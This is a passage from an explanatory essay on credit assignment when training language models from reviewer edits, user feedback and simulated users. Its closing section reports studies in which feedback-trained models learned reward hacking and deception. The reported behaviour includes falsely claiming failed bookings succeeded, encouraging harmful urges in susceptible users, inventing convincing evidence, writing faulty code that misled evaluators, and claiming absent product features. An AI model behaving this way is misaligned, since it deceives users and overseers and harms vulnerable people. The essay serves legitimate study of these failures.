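Redistribution uses the same arithmetic to change the reward itself. In RUDDER, a 2019 method that Zhang describes, a model predicts the final result from each partial record of a task. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward, instead of a single reward at the end. Later methods do this for language models with a small network that estimates progress.

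Developers with a reward model can also redistribute a reward among tokens. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how the reward model's score would change if the policy made each token slightly more or less likely. Tokens where the planned update should raise the score get a larger share of the reward, while the average over the reply stays the same. The method beat plain GRPO in all four settings they tested. The rewards came from existing reward models trained on general preferences, so any mistake in such a model would also affect how the method credits individual tokens.

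### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of a task. For maths, developers can create its training labels automatically. They take a solution up to some step, have a model finish it several times, and mark the step as good if enough attempts reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning can then use the reward model's scores as rewards for each step.

Adding up those scores lets a model raise its total by taking extra harmless steps. Suppose a task has nine steps that score 0.9 and one serious error that scores 0.1, for a total of 8.2. Five more harmless steps raise the total to 12.7 without fixing the error. A method called PURE, which Zhang also describes, instead values a position by the worst score still to come. The serious error then keeps the value at 0.1, however many harmless steps are added.

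Support work rarely has a right answer to label the steps against. A search's usefulness depends on what it returned, and the value of a clarifying question is partly a matter of opinion. The survey describes a mixed design that suits such cases better, in which a program scores the turns it can check and a language model judges the others. At the desk, a program could check that a search returned the policy for the customer's country. That would catch the error at turn 3 without taking reviewers' time, but someone has to anticipate the error to write the check.

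A reviewer who rejects a task could also mark the first bad turn. This would be very informative, but the reviewer would have to read all 40 turns, while an ordinary verdict may only require checking the final refund.

### Credit from the words a reviewer changed

An edit already contains some credit assignment, because the reviewer changed some words and kept others. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes a training method that uses these word-level choices. Their product drafts medical notes from recorded conversations, and doctors and scribes correct the drafts as part of their normal work. The product did not record keystrokes, so Yao and colleagues used an alignment algorithm to match each draft to its corrected version. Training then lowers the probability of words the editor removed and raises the probability of words the editor kept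 or added.

If $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ given the text before it, the loss following those aims is

$$L = -w_1\sum_{\text{removed}}\log(1-p_t)\; -\; w_2\sum_{\text{kept}}\log p_t\; -\; w_3\sum_{\text{added}}\log p_t$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each group. Removed tokens come from the draft, added tokens come from the corrected text, and kept tokens count in both.

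Suppose the desk's model writes "Your refund will arrive in 3 days" and the reviewer changes "3" to "10". The other six words match. If the model gave "3" a probability of 0.8 and "10" a probability of 0.05, then with both weights set to 1, "3" adds 1.61 to the loss and "10" adds 3.00. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, those amounts fall to 0.36 and 0.51. A rejection without an edit would have penalised "Your refund will arrive" as heavily as the wrong number.

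The method also works well when the reviewer deletes a false "not", because only that word is penalized. It works less well when the reviewer has to add a negation. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a patient reports no more chest pain, the draft says "chest pain", and the editor changes it to "Denies chest pain." The alignment counts both words of the draft as kept. Training therefore reinforces the misleading draft while also raising the probability of starting with "Denies", which works against it.

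Yao and colleagues trained on 1,279 short summaries from the notes of seven doctors, and report better results than with DPO on these edits. This is one of the few studies of token credit that use corrections people made while doing their jobs. Each summary covered one part of a conversation, so there was no need to decide which turn to blame.

The answer to that question can change what the model should learn from an edit. Suppose that, before writing "3 days", the model searched for the refund policy and retrieved the page for domestic customers, which gives a time of three days. The customer lives abroad, where refunds take ten days. "3" was the right word to write given that page. Penalising it teaches the model to contradict its sources and leaves the search that caused the error unpenalised.

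The company could check this by putting the correct page in the model's context and generating the reply again. If the model now writes "10", the search caused the error, and if it still writes "3", the writing step did. The model may also have found the right page when that page was out of date. The knowledge base then needs correcting, and the model has nothing to learn. Zhang separates bad decisions from missing information in a similar way, and notes that most current methods do not.

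### Replaying a decision

Regenerating the reply with a different page is a small replay. More generally, developers can restore the state just before a decision, run the model several times with its original choice and several times with an alternative, and compare the average results. If reviewers approve two of ten refunds after the original lookup and eight of ten after a different one, the estimated effect of the original lookup is −0.6, with a standard error of about 0.18. This requires 20 verdicts for one decision, or 800 for all 40 turns. A reward model could score the replays instead, but they would then measure each decision's effect on the reward model's score rather than on reviewers' verdicts.

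Developers can assign credit with fewer resources by having a language model read the finished task and imagine how it would have gone with a different choice, but the credit is then only as good as the imagined continuation. They can also compare existing runs. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) trains agents that work by typing shell commands. Its method groups attempts at the same task in which the agent issued structurally similar commands at the same turn, then adjusts the credit for each command according to the results. On one set of information-finding tasks, the method answered 46.5% correctly, compared with 25.5% for the best of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. On a set of operating-system tasks, it scored 58.6%, below the 61.4% that one of those methods scored. Programs graded the answers, and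 training used four attempts at every task, which a live customer does not provide.

### Why a log may not reveal a decision's effect

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published from January 2024 through July 2026, 56 of which propose a way to assign credit. It also includes two propositions about when the effect of a decision can be known.

The first supports replay. Let $a$ be the action the model took and $a'$ an alternative. If developers restore the same state before each action, and continue and score both branches under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of

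$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{same state},\, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{same state},\, a']$$

Whether a decision helped depends on the alternative and on what happens afterwards. A lookup may seem harmful compared with a better search but useful compared with no search. The comparison also strictly requires the same starting state. Replaying an old conversation does not restore a database that has since changed, and may not even exactly reproduce the model's internal state. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary on their own.

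The second proposition is that, without such a replay, a text log may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves it with a small constructed example, which translates easily to the support desk. Suppose half the customers have an open complaint. The model sees this in an account field that the log does not keep, and it apologises to exactly those customers. Reviewers approve every reply. The log shows apologies in half the conversations and approval in all of them, which is consistent with two opposite explanations:

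| Customer | What happened | Without that choice, in case A | Without that choice, in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open complaint | Apology, approved | Rejected | Approved |
| No complaint | No apology, approved | Approved | Rejected |

In case A, half the customers approve only if the reply apologises, and an apology never causes a rejection, so apologising raises the approval rate by 50 points on average. In case B, an apology never wins an approval and would have caused half the replies to be rejected, so it lowers the rate by 50 points. Both cases produce the same log, so collecting more conversations would not distinguish them.

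This is confounding, and the example is deliberately extreme. But live work has many hidden influences of this kind and few chances to replay. Nobody can return a customer to the mood they were in before turn 5, or get a fresh response to a question they have already answered. A payment may be irreversible, and a website may have changed. A simulated customer can be replayed, but the result then depends on how well the simulator imitates real customers.

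Escalation makes replay somewhat easier, because the reviewer judges an action before it takes effect. The refund has not gone out, so a company that saved the customer's record and the policy pages could rerun the conversation from turn 3, as long as the later turns only read data. The reviewer could then judge one alternative refund as well as the original.

Companies can also make their logs more informative. Zhang gives two conditions for estimating an action's effect from logs alone: nothing outside the log may influence both the action and the result, and each action must have had some chance of being taken. A language model usually picks its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend only on its context. If the log holds the entire context, including every account field and retrieved page, nothing outside the log can influence the model's choice, so the first condition holds.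 The apology example arises only if the log omits a field that the model saw. The second condition is harder to meet when the model is nearly certain. If it always searches the domestic policy first, the logs contain no evidence of what another search would have achieved. Even if both conditions hold, the log can only be used to estimate an average effect over many conversations, not to identify which turn ruined a particular one.

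### Assigning credit to turns and tokens together

Two methods from 2026 assign credit to both actions and tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first divides the advantage of a whole task among its actions, using changes in value like those in the refund table. To train the value estimates, it restores two saved states from a task and runs four short continuations from each. It then divides each action's credit among the action's tokens using a hindsight teacher, here a copy of the model that is shown what happened after the action.

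The shares within an action must average one, and none can be negative. Suppose the bad lookup has a credit of −0.47 and four tokens, one of which names the wrong country. If that token's share is 2.8 and the others' are 0.4 each, it gets a credit of about −1.32 and the others get about −0.19 each, which still averages −0.47. The teacher can therefore concentrate the negative credit on particular tokens, but it cannot change the average or make any token's credit positive.

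The tests used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, with household tasks described in text, WebShop, an imitation shopping site, and ScienceWorld, with simple science experiments. Success rates were 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points higher than with the method Ma and colleagues set out to improve. Most of the benefit came from dividing credit among actions. Removing this division lowered success rates by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, while removing the division among tokens made almost no difference on ALFWorld and lowered them by 1.6 and 2.1 points on the other two. The new method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment.

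Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, avoid replay by training one critic to make two predictions, one before each turn and one before each token. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\bigl(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{token}}_k\bigr)$$

where $\bar A^{\text{token}}_k$ is the average over the turn's tokens and $\alpha$ sets how much the token differences count. Subtracting that average keeps the token estimates from changing the total credit for the turn. The trained model succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, 76.0% of WebShop tasks and 52.2% of ScienceWorld tasks, better than every method Chen and colleagues compared it with. A small critic with two layers worked better than a full-sized one with 28 in their tests on the first two environments.

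Hu and colleagues, who give every token in a task the same advantage, report success on 98.3% of familiar and 96.5% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The set-ups differ too much to rank the methods, but a high score on ALFWorld evidently doesn't require assigning credit to individual decisions. Many results in this field also come from a single training run. Only ten of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in detail reported repeated runs. Ma and colleagues trained with three random seeds and improved on the older method every time. VETTA's ALFWorld and WebShop figures also use three seeds, but those varied only how the trained model generated its answers.

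Neither method used human verdicts, because all three environments can check automatically whether the agent succeeded. They can also supply far more results than a review queue. Ma and colleagues trained for 150 updates on 128 attempts each, which gives 19,200 results, not counting the extra continuations. The support desk would need 64 days to collect that many verdicts.

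## Experiments with simulated users and logged conversations

A reviewer who rejects a refund and adds "this customer lives abroad" gives developers much more information than a single negative reward for 40 turns. Several experiments since 2025 have trained models on such comments, taken either from public chat logs, where a user's next message often contains an objection, or from a second language model playing the user.

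### The hindsight teacher

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

The software already has the probability that the model gave each token of its answer. It now adds the objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then rescores its old answer with this longer prompt, without writing anything new. The change in each token's log-probability becomes that token's advantage:

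$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model first gave the token at position $i$, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability it gives the same token once the prompt includes the objection. The model with the objection in its prompt is the hindsight teacher. Training uses these advantages in the ordinary policy gradient, which on average has the same effect as moving the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

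Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.90, and the teacher gives it 0.95. The advantage for "YES" is then about 0.05. If the model gave the comma after it 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the comma's advantage is −2.48. The probability of "water" may hardly change, because even the teacher expects more words after "YES" and a comma. Most of the penalty therefore falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. This doesn't require anyone to write a corrected answer or train a reward model.

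Messages that contain no feedback seem to do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then sent an unrelated multiplication problem, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. A request for a more formal tone produced large negative advantages for words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. But the correction depends on the answer, so a better answer need not get a higher advantage. One assumption is that the teacher follows Bayes' rule. Suppose half the model's answers are good and nearly always earn thanks, and the other half are bad and nearly always draw a complaint. By Bayes' rule, a complaint is evidence that the answer was bad, so it would raise the teacher's probability of a bad answer from 0.5 to nearly 1, and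 training would reinforce bad answers. The method therefore depends on the model treating the complaint as an instruction about what to write, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Training on 14,000 conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, which consists of roughly 3% of WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT models. The WildFeedback conversations were chosen for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. After removing conversations with no follow-up, the researchers had 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a context, an answer and the user's next message. They trained four models and tested them before and after training on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use a language model as the judge; IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions;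 and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
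| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding, the only drop of more than 0.1 points. It also had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Many of the other gains were below one point.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the data were off-policy for all four models. Correcting for this with importance weights would have required the original token probabilities, which the log does not contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues rescored the logged answers without this correction and accepted the resulting bias. The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

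Some evidence suggests that the users' messages caused the gains. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat, which contains less feedback, raised its AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points instead of 2.6 and lowered its maths and coding score by 0.6. A more direct test would replace each user's message with one from an unrelated conversation and train again.

Related work in maths shows why such a test matters. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examined teacher models that could see a worked solution. These teachers solved hard problems but did not reliably recognise errors in the student's work, and their token probabilities were not higher for correct attempts. Teachers that saw only the problem often trained the student as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student did not, so the student was mostly learning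 from the teacher's way of reasoning.

Extra information can do damage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes an experiment in which self-distillation lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. The review attributes the drop to the kind of information used, not to the method. "YES or NO only" is probably harmless, because the model could have followed the original instruction. But if a reviewer's comment includes a delivery date from a screen the model can't see, the teacher will favour that date, which creates the same problem as training on an edit that adds one.

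*H2SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using the teacher differently after correct and wrong answers. After a correct answer, the reward sets the direction of the update and the teacher only adjusts its size for each token. After a wrong answer, the model learns to match a teacher that has seen a hint. On logic puzzles and maths, Qwen3-14B averaged 36.5% with this method, 27.2% with GRPO and 24.0% with a method that always matched the teacher. A support desk could try the same approach, using the reviewer's verdict to tell success from failure and the reviewer's comment as the hint.

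### A vote on every turn and a hint on some

Many of a model's replies get a reaction but no usable correction, so *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a simple reward with a hindsight teacher. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent people can run on their own computers. After each turn, a judge model votes +1, −1 or 0 several times based on what happened next, such as the user's reply or a tool's error message, and the majority vote becomes the reward for the whole turn. If the user's reply also contains a correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint, and the agent's own model acts as the teacher with that hint in its prompt. Training adds the reward and teacher losses together and updates the model after every 16 samples.

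A vague or mistaken hint can produce a teacher that would have written a very different answer, which makes training unstable. The system therefore generates several candidate hints. At each position in the old answer, it compares the model's four most probable tokens with the four most probable under each hint, then keeps the hint with the most overlap. It also clips each change in log-probability to between −1 and 1, so the comma's −2.48 would become −1. These precautions could reject or weaken a correct hint that calls for a large change, such as starting again with another country's refund policy.

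Wang and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-32B playing three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session began with a request that did not mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the preference three sessions in a row. In joint training all three users shared one model, while in separate training each had their own. The figures are averages over the three users and five trials.

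| Method | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were slow, probably because only some turns contained a correction. Under separate training, the combined method tied with Mem0, which stores information about a user and adds it to later prompts without changing the model. For the student, Mem0 was faster, at 13.4 sessions compared with 19.2. Unlike training, however, memory makes every later prompt longer.

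With a larger agent model, choosing hints by overlap took about 12.5 sessions, while choosing them at random took 16.1, no better than the 15.8 for votes alone. Results also depended on the teacher's alternatives. The method normally compares the agent's four most likely tokens at each position, and using only the token the agent had written raised the joint figure from 10.3 to 31.0 sessions. Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate advantages from the written token alone, so their method might also benefit from more alternatives.

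The preferences in this test were easy to satisfy and check. The student objected to bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant to grading comments under 100 tokens, and the teacher to a lack of phrases such as "well done!" An agent could satisfy all three preferences and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a similar test on summaries, with Qwen3-8B playing a user who liked concise, casual writing for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the untrained one in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preference was reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted quickly. But Qwen3-8B was also the judge, and it was instructed to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so the comparisons did not measure whether the summaries were accurate.

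Cursor uses hints to train its commercial coding agent, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). The agent sometimes calls a tool that does not exist, receives a "Tool not found" error and continues. One such error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the faulty call and uses the model with the reminder as the teacher. For that turn only, training moves the probabilities of the model without the reminder towards the teacher's, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole task.

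Cursor used the technique for tool errors, coding style and communication. It did not report the hints' effect separately, and Composer 2.5 also had 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as the previous release, so the model's overall improvement is weak evidence for the hints. Cursor constructed the hints itself, and its training on live users' responses is a separate method.

### Rewriting the answer

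A user's objection can also help the model write a better answer, which developers can then use for preference training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, calls this approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). The model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt includes a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

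Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. In a review queue, by contrast, approvals far outnumber corrections.

In the test of RLHI, an OpenAI model compared each system's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to the same users. Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of the comparisons before RLHI and 52.0% after it. A model trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the user's follow-up, won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained required no feedback. The feedback made even less difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scored 20.9% before training, 34.7% after training on rewrites from scratch and 35.2% after RLHI.

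RLHI's gains also depended heavily on two filters, a reward model that discarded rewrites scoring below the original and a second quality filter. With filtering, RLHI gained 23.4 points on the test with users' conversations and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Ten people compared answers from the trained and untrained models and preferred the trained model's answers 72.6% of the time. This is useful evidence that the training improved the answers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from users' comments rather than from rewriting and filtering.

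The design may also have understated the value of feedback. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A user's complaint that ChatGPT had left out statistics might therefore follow a Llama answer that included them. In a separate test on maths, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, using labels from human annotators. Training on these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

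### Whether an objection applies to the next user

The main evidence against learning from chat logs comes from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), where praise was a poor guide to quality. Users tended to praise models for complying with inappropriate requests, and in one of the two logs, many praised answers were responses to attempts to bypass safety rules. Training on praise alone could therefore reward the answers a company most wants to prevent.

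Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. They trained two small models on each set of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, training on the answers written with the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model worse at following detailed instructions.

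Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies partly in the evaluation. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time when it saw it and 70% when it did not. The smaller model did so 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. A language model then compared pairs in which only the revision made with the complaint had resolved it. It preferred that revision in only 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's.

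Those percentages are less certain than they look, because another language model judged whether each complaint had been resolved. On real conversations, it agreed only weakly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was much more reliable on answers with deliberately planted errors, where kappa was 0.81. Feedback also improved those answers, raising the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%.

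Both papers could be right, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint improves the answer it was about, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it improves answers to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified only 47.9% of complaints as relevant to everyone asking the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint helps the model correct that recipe, but a model that learned to make every recipe vegan would disappoint most people.

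Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose dividing each message into parts before training. Suppose a customer writes, "The fee is €15, not €10. I'd like bullet points. And where is my other order?" The correct fee belongs in every valid answer, so a hindsight teacher would train the model's default behaviour on it. Bullet points are optional, so a separate component would learn when to add them. The question about the other order doesn't evaluate the first answer, so it leads to no update. The model sorts the parts itself, so if it mistook a preference for a correction, training would make that preference part of its default behaviour.

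### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users avoid some of this noise because researchers set their goals, but they object differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customers. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators gave too much information at once and were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach instead of complaining. A training method that learns from complaints would miss those mistakes.

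The simulators made agents look more successful overall. However, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

Simulated users can also object at the wrong times. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly endorsed or challenged a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The simulator's response also depended much more on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when another language model judged the assistant correct and 49% when that model judged the assistant incorrect. The corresponding rates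 for real users were 19% and 24%.

Objections from a simulator like this one contain more information about factual errors than real users' objections do. An experiment that trains on them could therefore make learning from users look easier than it is. Other simulators were closer to people in their responses to being challenged, but two of these, both based on Claude models, objected far too often, up to 50% of the time after a challenge.

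Simulations may still be useful for choosing between training methods. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models and had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulation ranked the models much as the people did, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own earlier judgements would have. Judging by these results, a simulation might show which way of using edits works better on average, but not what a particular reviewer would reject.

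### From users to reviewers

Even perfectly simulated customers would not be a substitute for reviewers. Customers judge whether a reply gives them what they want, so they might welcome a refund they are not entitled to, which a reviewer is supposed to reject. Training the support desk's model on customers' reactions could therefore reward replies that training on reviewers' verdicts would penalize.

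Reviewers may also write less than the users in the chat experiments, which mostly selected conversations where the user had typed a reaction. A reviewer can approve or reject a reply without writing anything, and a bare rejection gives a hindsight teacher almost no information about which word to change. Logged users and simulators don't have a queue of 300 replies to review, so these experiments can't measure how often a tired reviewer approves a bad one. The experiments also don't include an escalation rule that decides which replies the reviewer sees.

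However, reviewers at one company follow the same policies, so their corrections may apply to the next customer more often than the 47.9% found in public conversations.

Before training on reviewers' comments, the support desk could test whether a hindsight teacher interprets them correctly. For edits that came with a written reason, it could give the teacher the reason but not the edited text, and have it rescore the original draft. If the largest negative advantages fall on the words the reviewer deleted, the teacher has correctly located the mistake. The test requires no training. At 60 edits a day, the desk would have about 180 examples in a month even if only one edit in ten had a written reason.

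## Experiments on gaming the reviewer

Reviewers can only reject the mistakes they notice, so training can raise the approval rate either by improving the model's outputs or by making their faults harder to see.

Suppose the 210 replies that the support desk approves each day include 30 faulty ones. The 90 that reviewers edit or reject are also faulty, so 120 of the 300 replies are faulty and reviewers miss a quarter of them. Training then raises approvals to 240. The model may now write only 80 faulty replies, with reviewers still missing a quarter, so 20 reach customers. Or it may still write 120, with reviewers now missing half, so 60 reach customers. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the second is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. The desk would have to recheck the approved replies more slowly to tell the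 two cases apart.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several rounds of the KTO method. Language models played users who told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, asked for advice about something risky such as trying smoking, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip.

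In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling. The model acting as a therapist came to encourage drug use, violence and theft. These changes took only a few rounds of training, although the original model had rarely behaved badly outside the risky-advice setting.

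Those results assume that every user rewards bad advice. In another test of the therapist, only some users did, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A spot check of 100 random conversations would include none of the susceptible users about one time in eight.

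Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

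Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users. The same is true of reviewers, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its output. This protection is weaker if earlier edits and comments stay in the conversation, or if the same reviewer handles every refund, since the topic then identifies the reviewer.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

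Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or from a general one trained on public preference votes. In a programming task, the model earned reward when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote only a few simple tests.

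Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval rate, in points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
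|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, but their arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

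A later check of the code considerably weakens the reading result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the software had cut each passage to about 482 tokens during training, which left too little text to determine the answer for 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. A model trained under those conditions could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

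Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They then cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little but can't fully explain the reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their models would have misled people.

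In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that withholding the passage was realistic because people with limited time cannot check long documents. That fairly describes a reviewer who approves a refund without opening the customer's record, but it supports the narrower conclusion that training on judgements made without the evidence can produce persuasive errors.

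The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Newer experiments with judges who cannot check

Later experiments have mostly used simulated judges, and they support the narrower conclusion. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave before finding out whether the product was suitable. Satisfaction rose during training, but the value of the purchases fell until customers would have been better off buying nothing.

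*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what assistants trained this way told customers. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could mostly still tell what was true and that training had mainly changed what it told customers.

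In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to argue for the prosecution in historical criminal trials. The reward was how much the model raised a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a neutral juror invented evidence in fewer trials than those trained against the sceptical one.

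Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic that another model detected. The penalty cut these tactics by more than half, but it also made the models much less persuasive than those trained without it. Models taught to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly when tested, yet they used about as many of these tactics as before.

### Approval before the outcome

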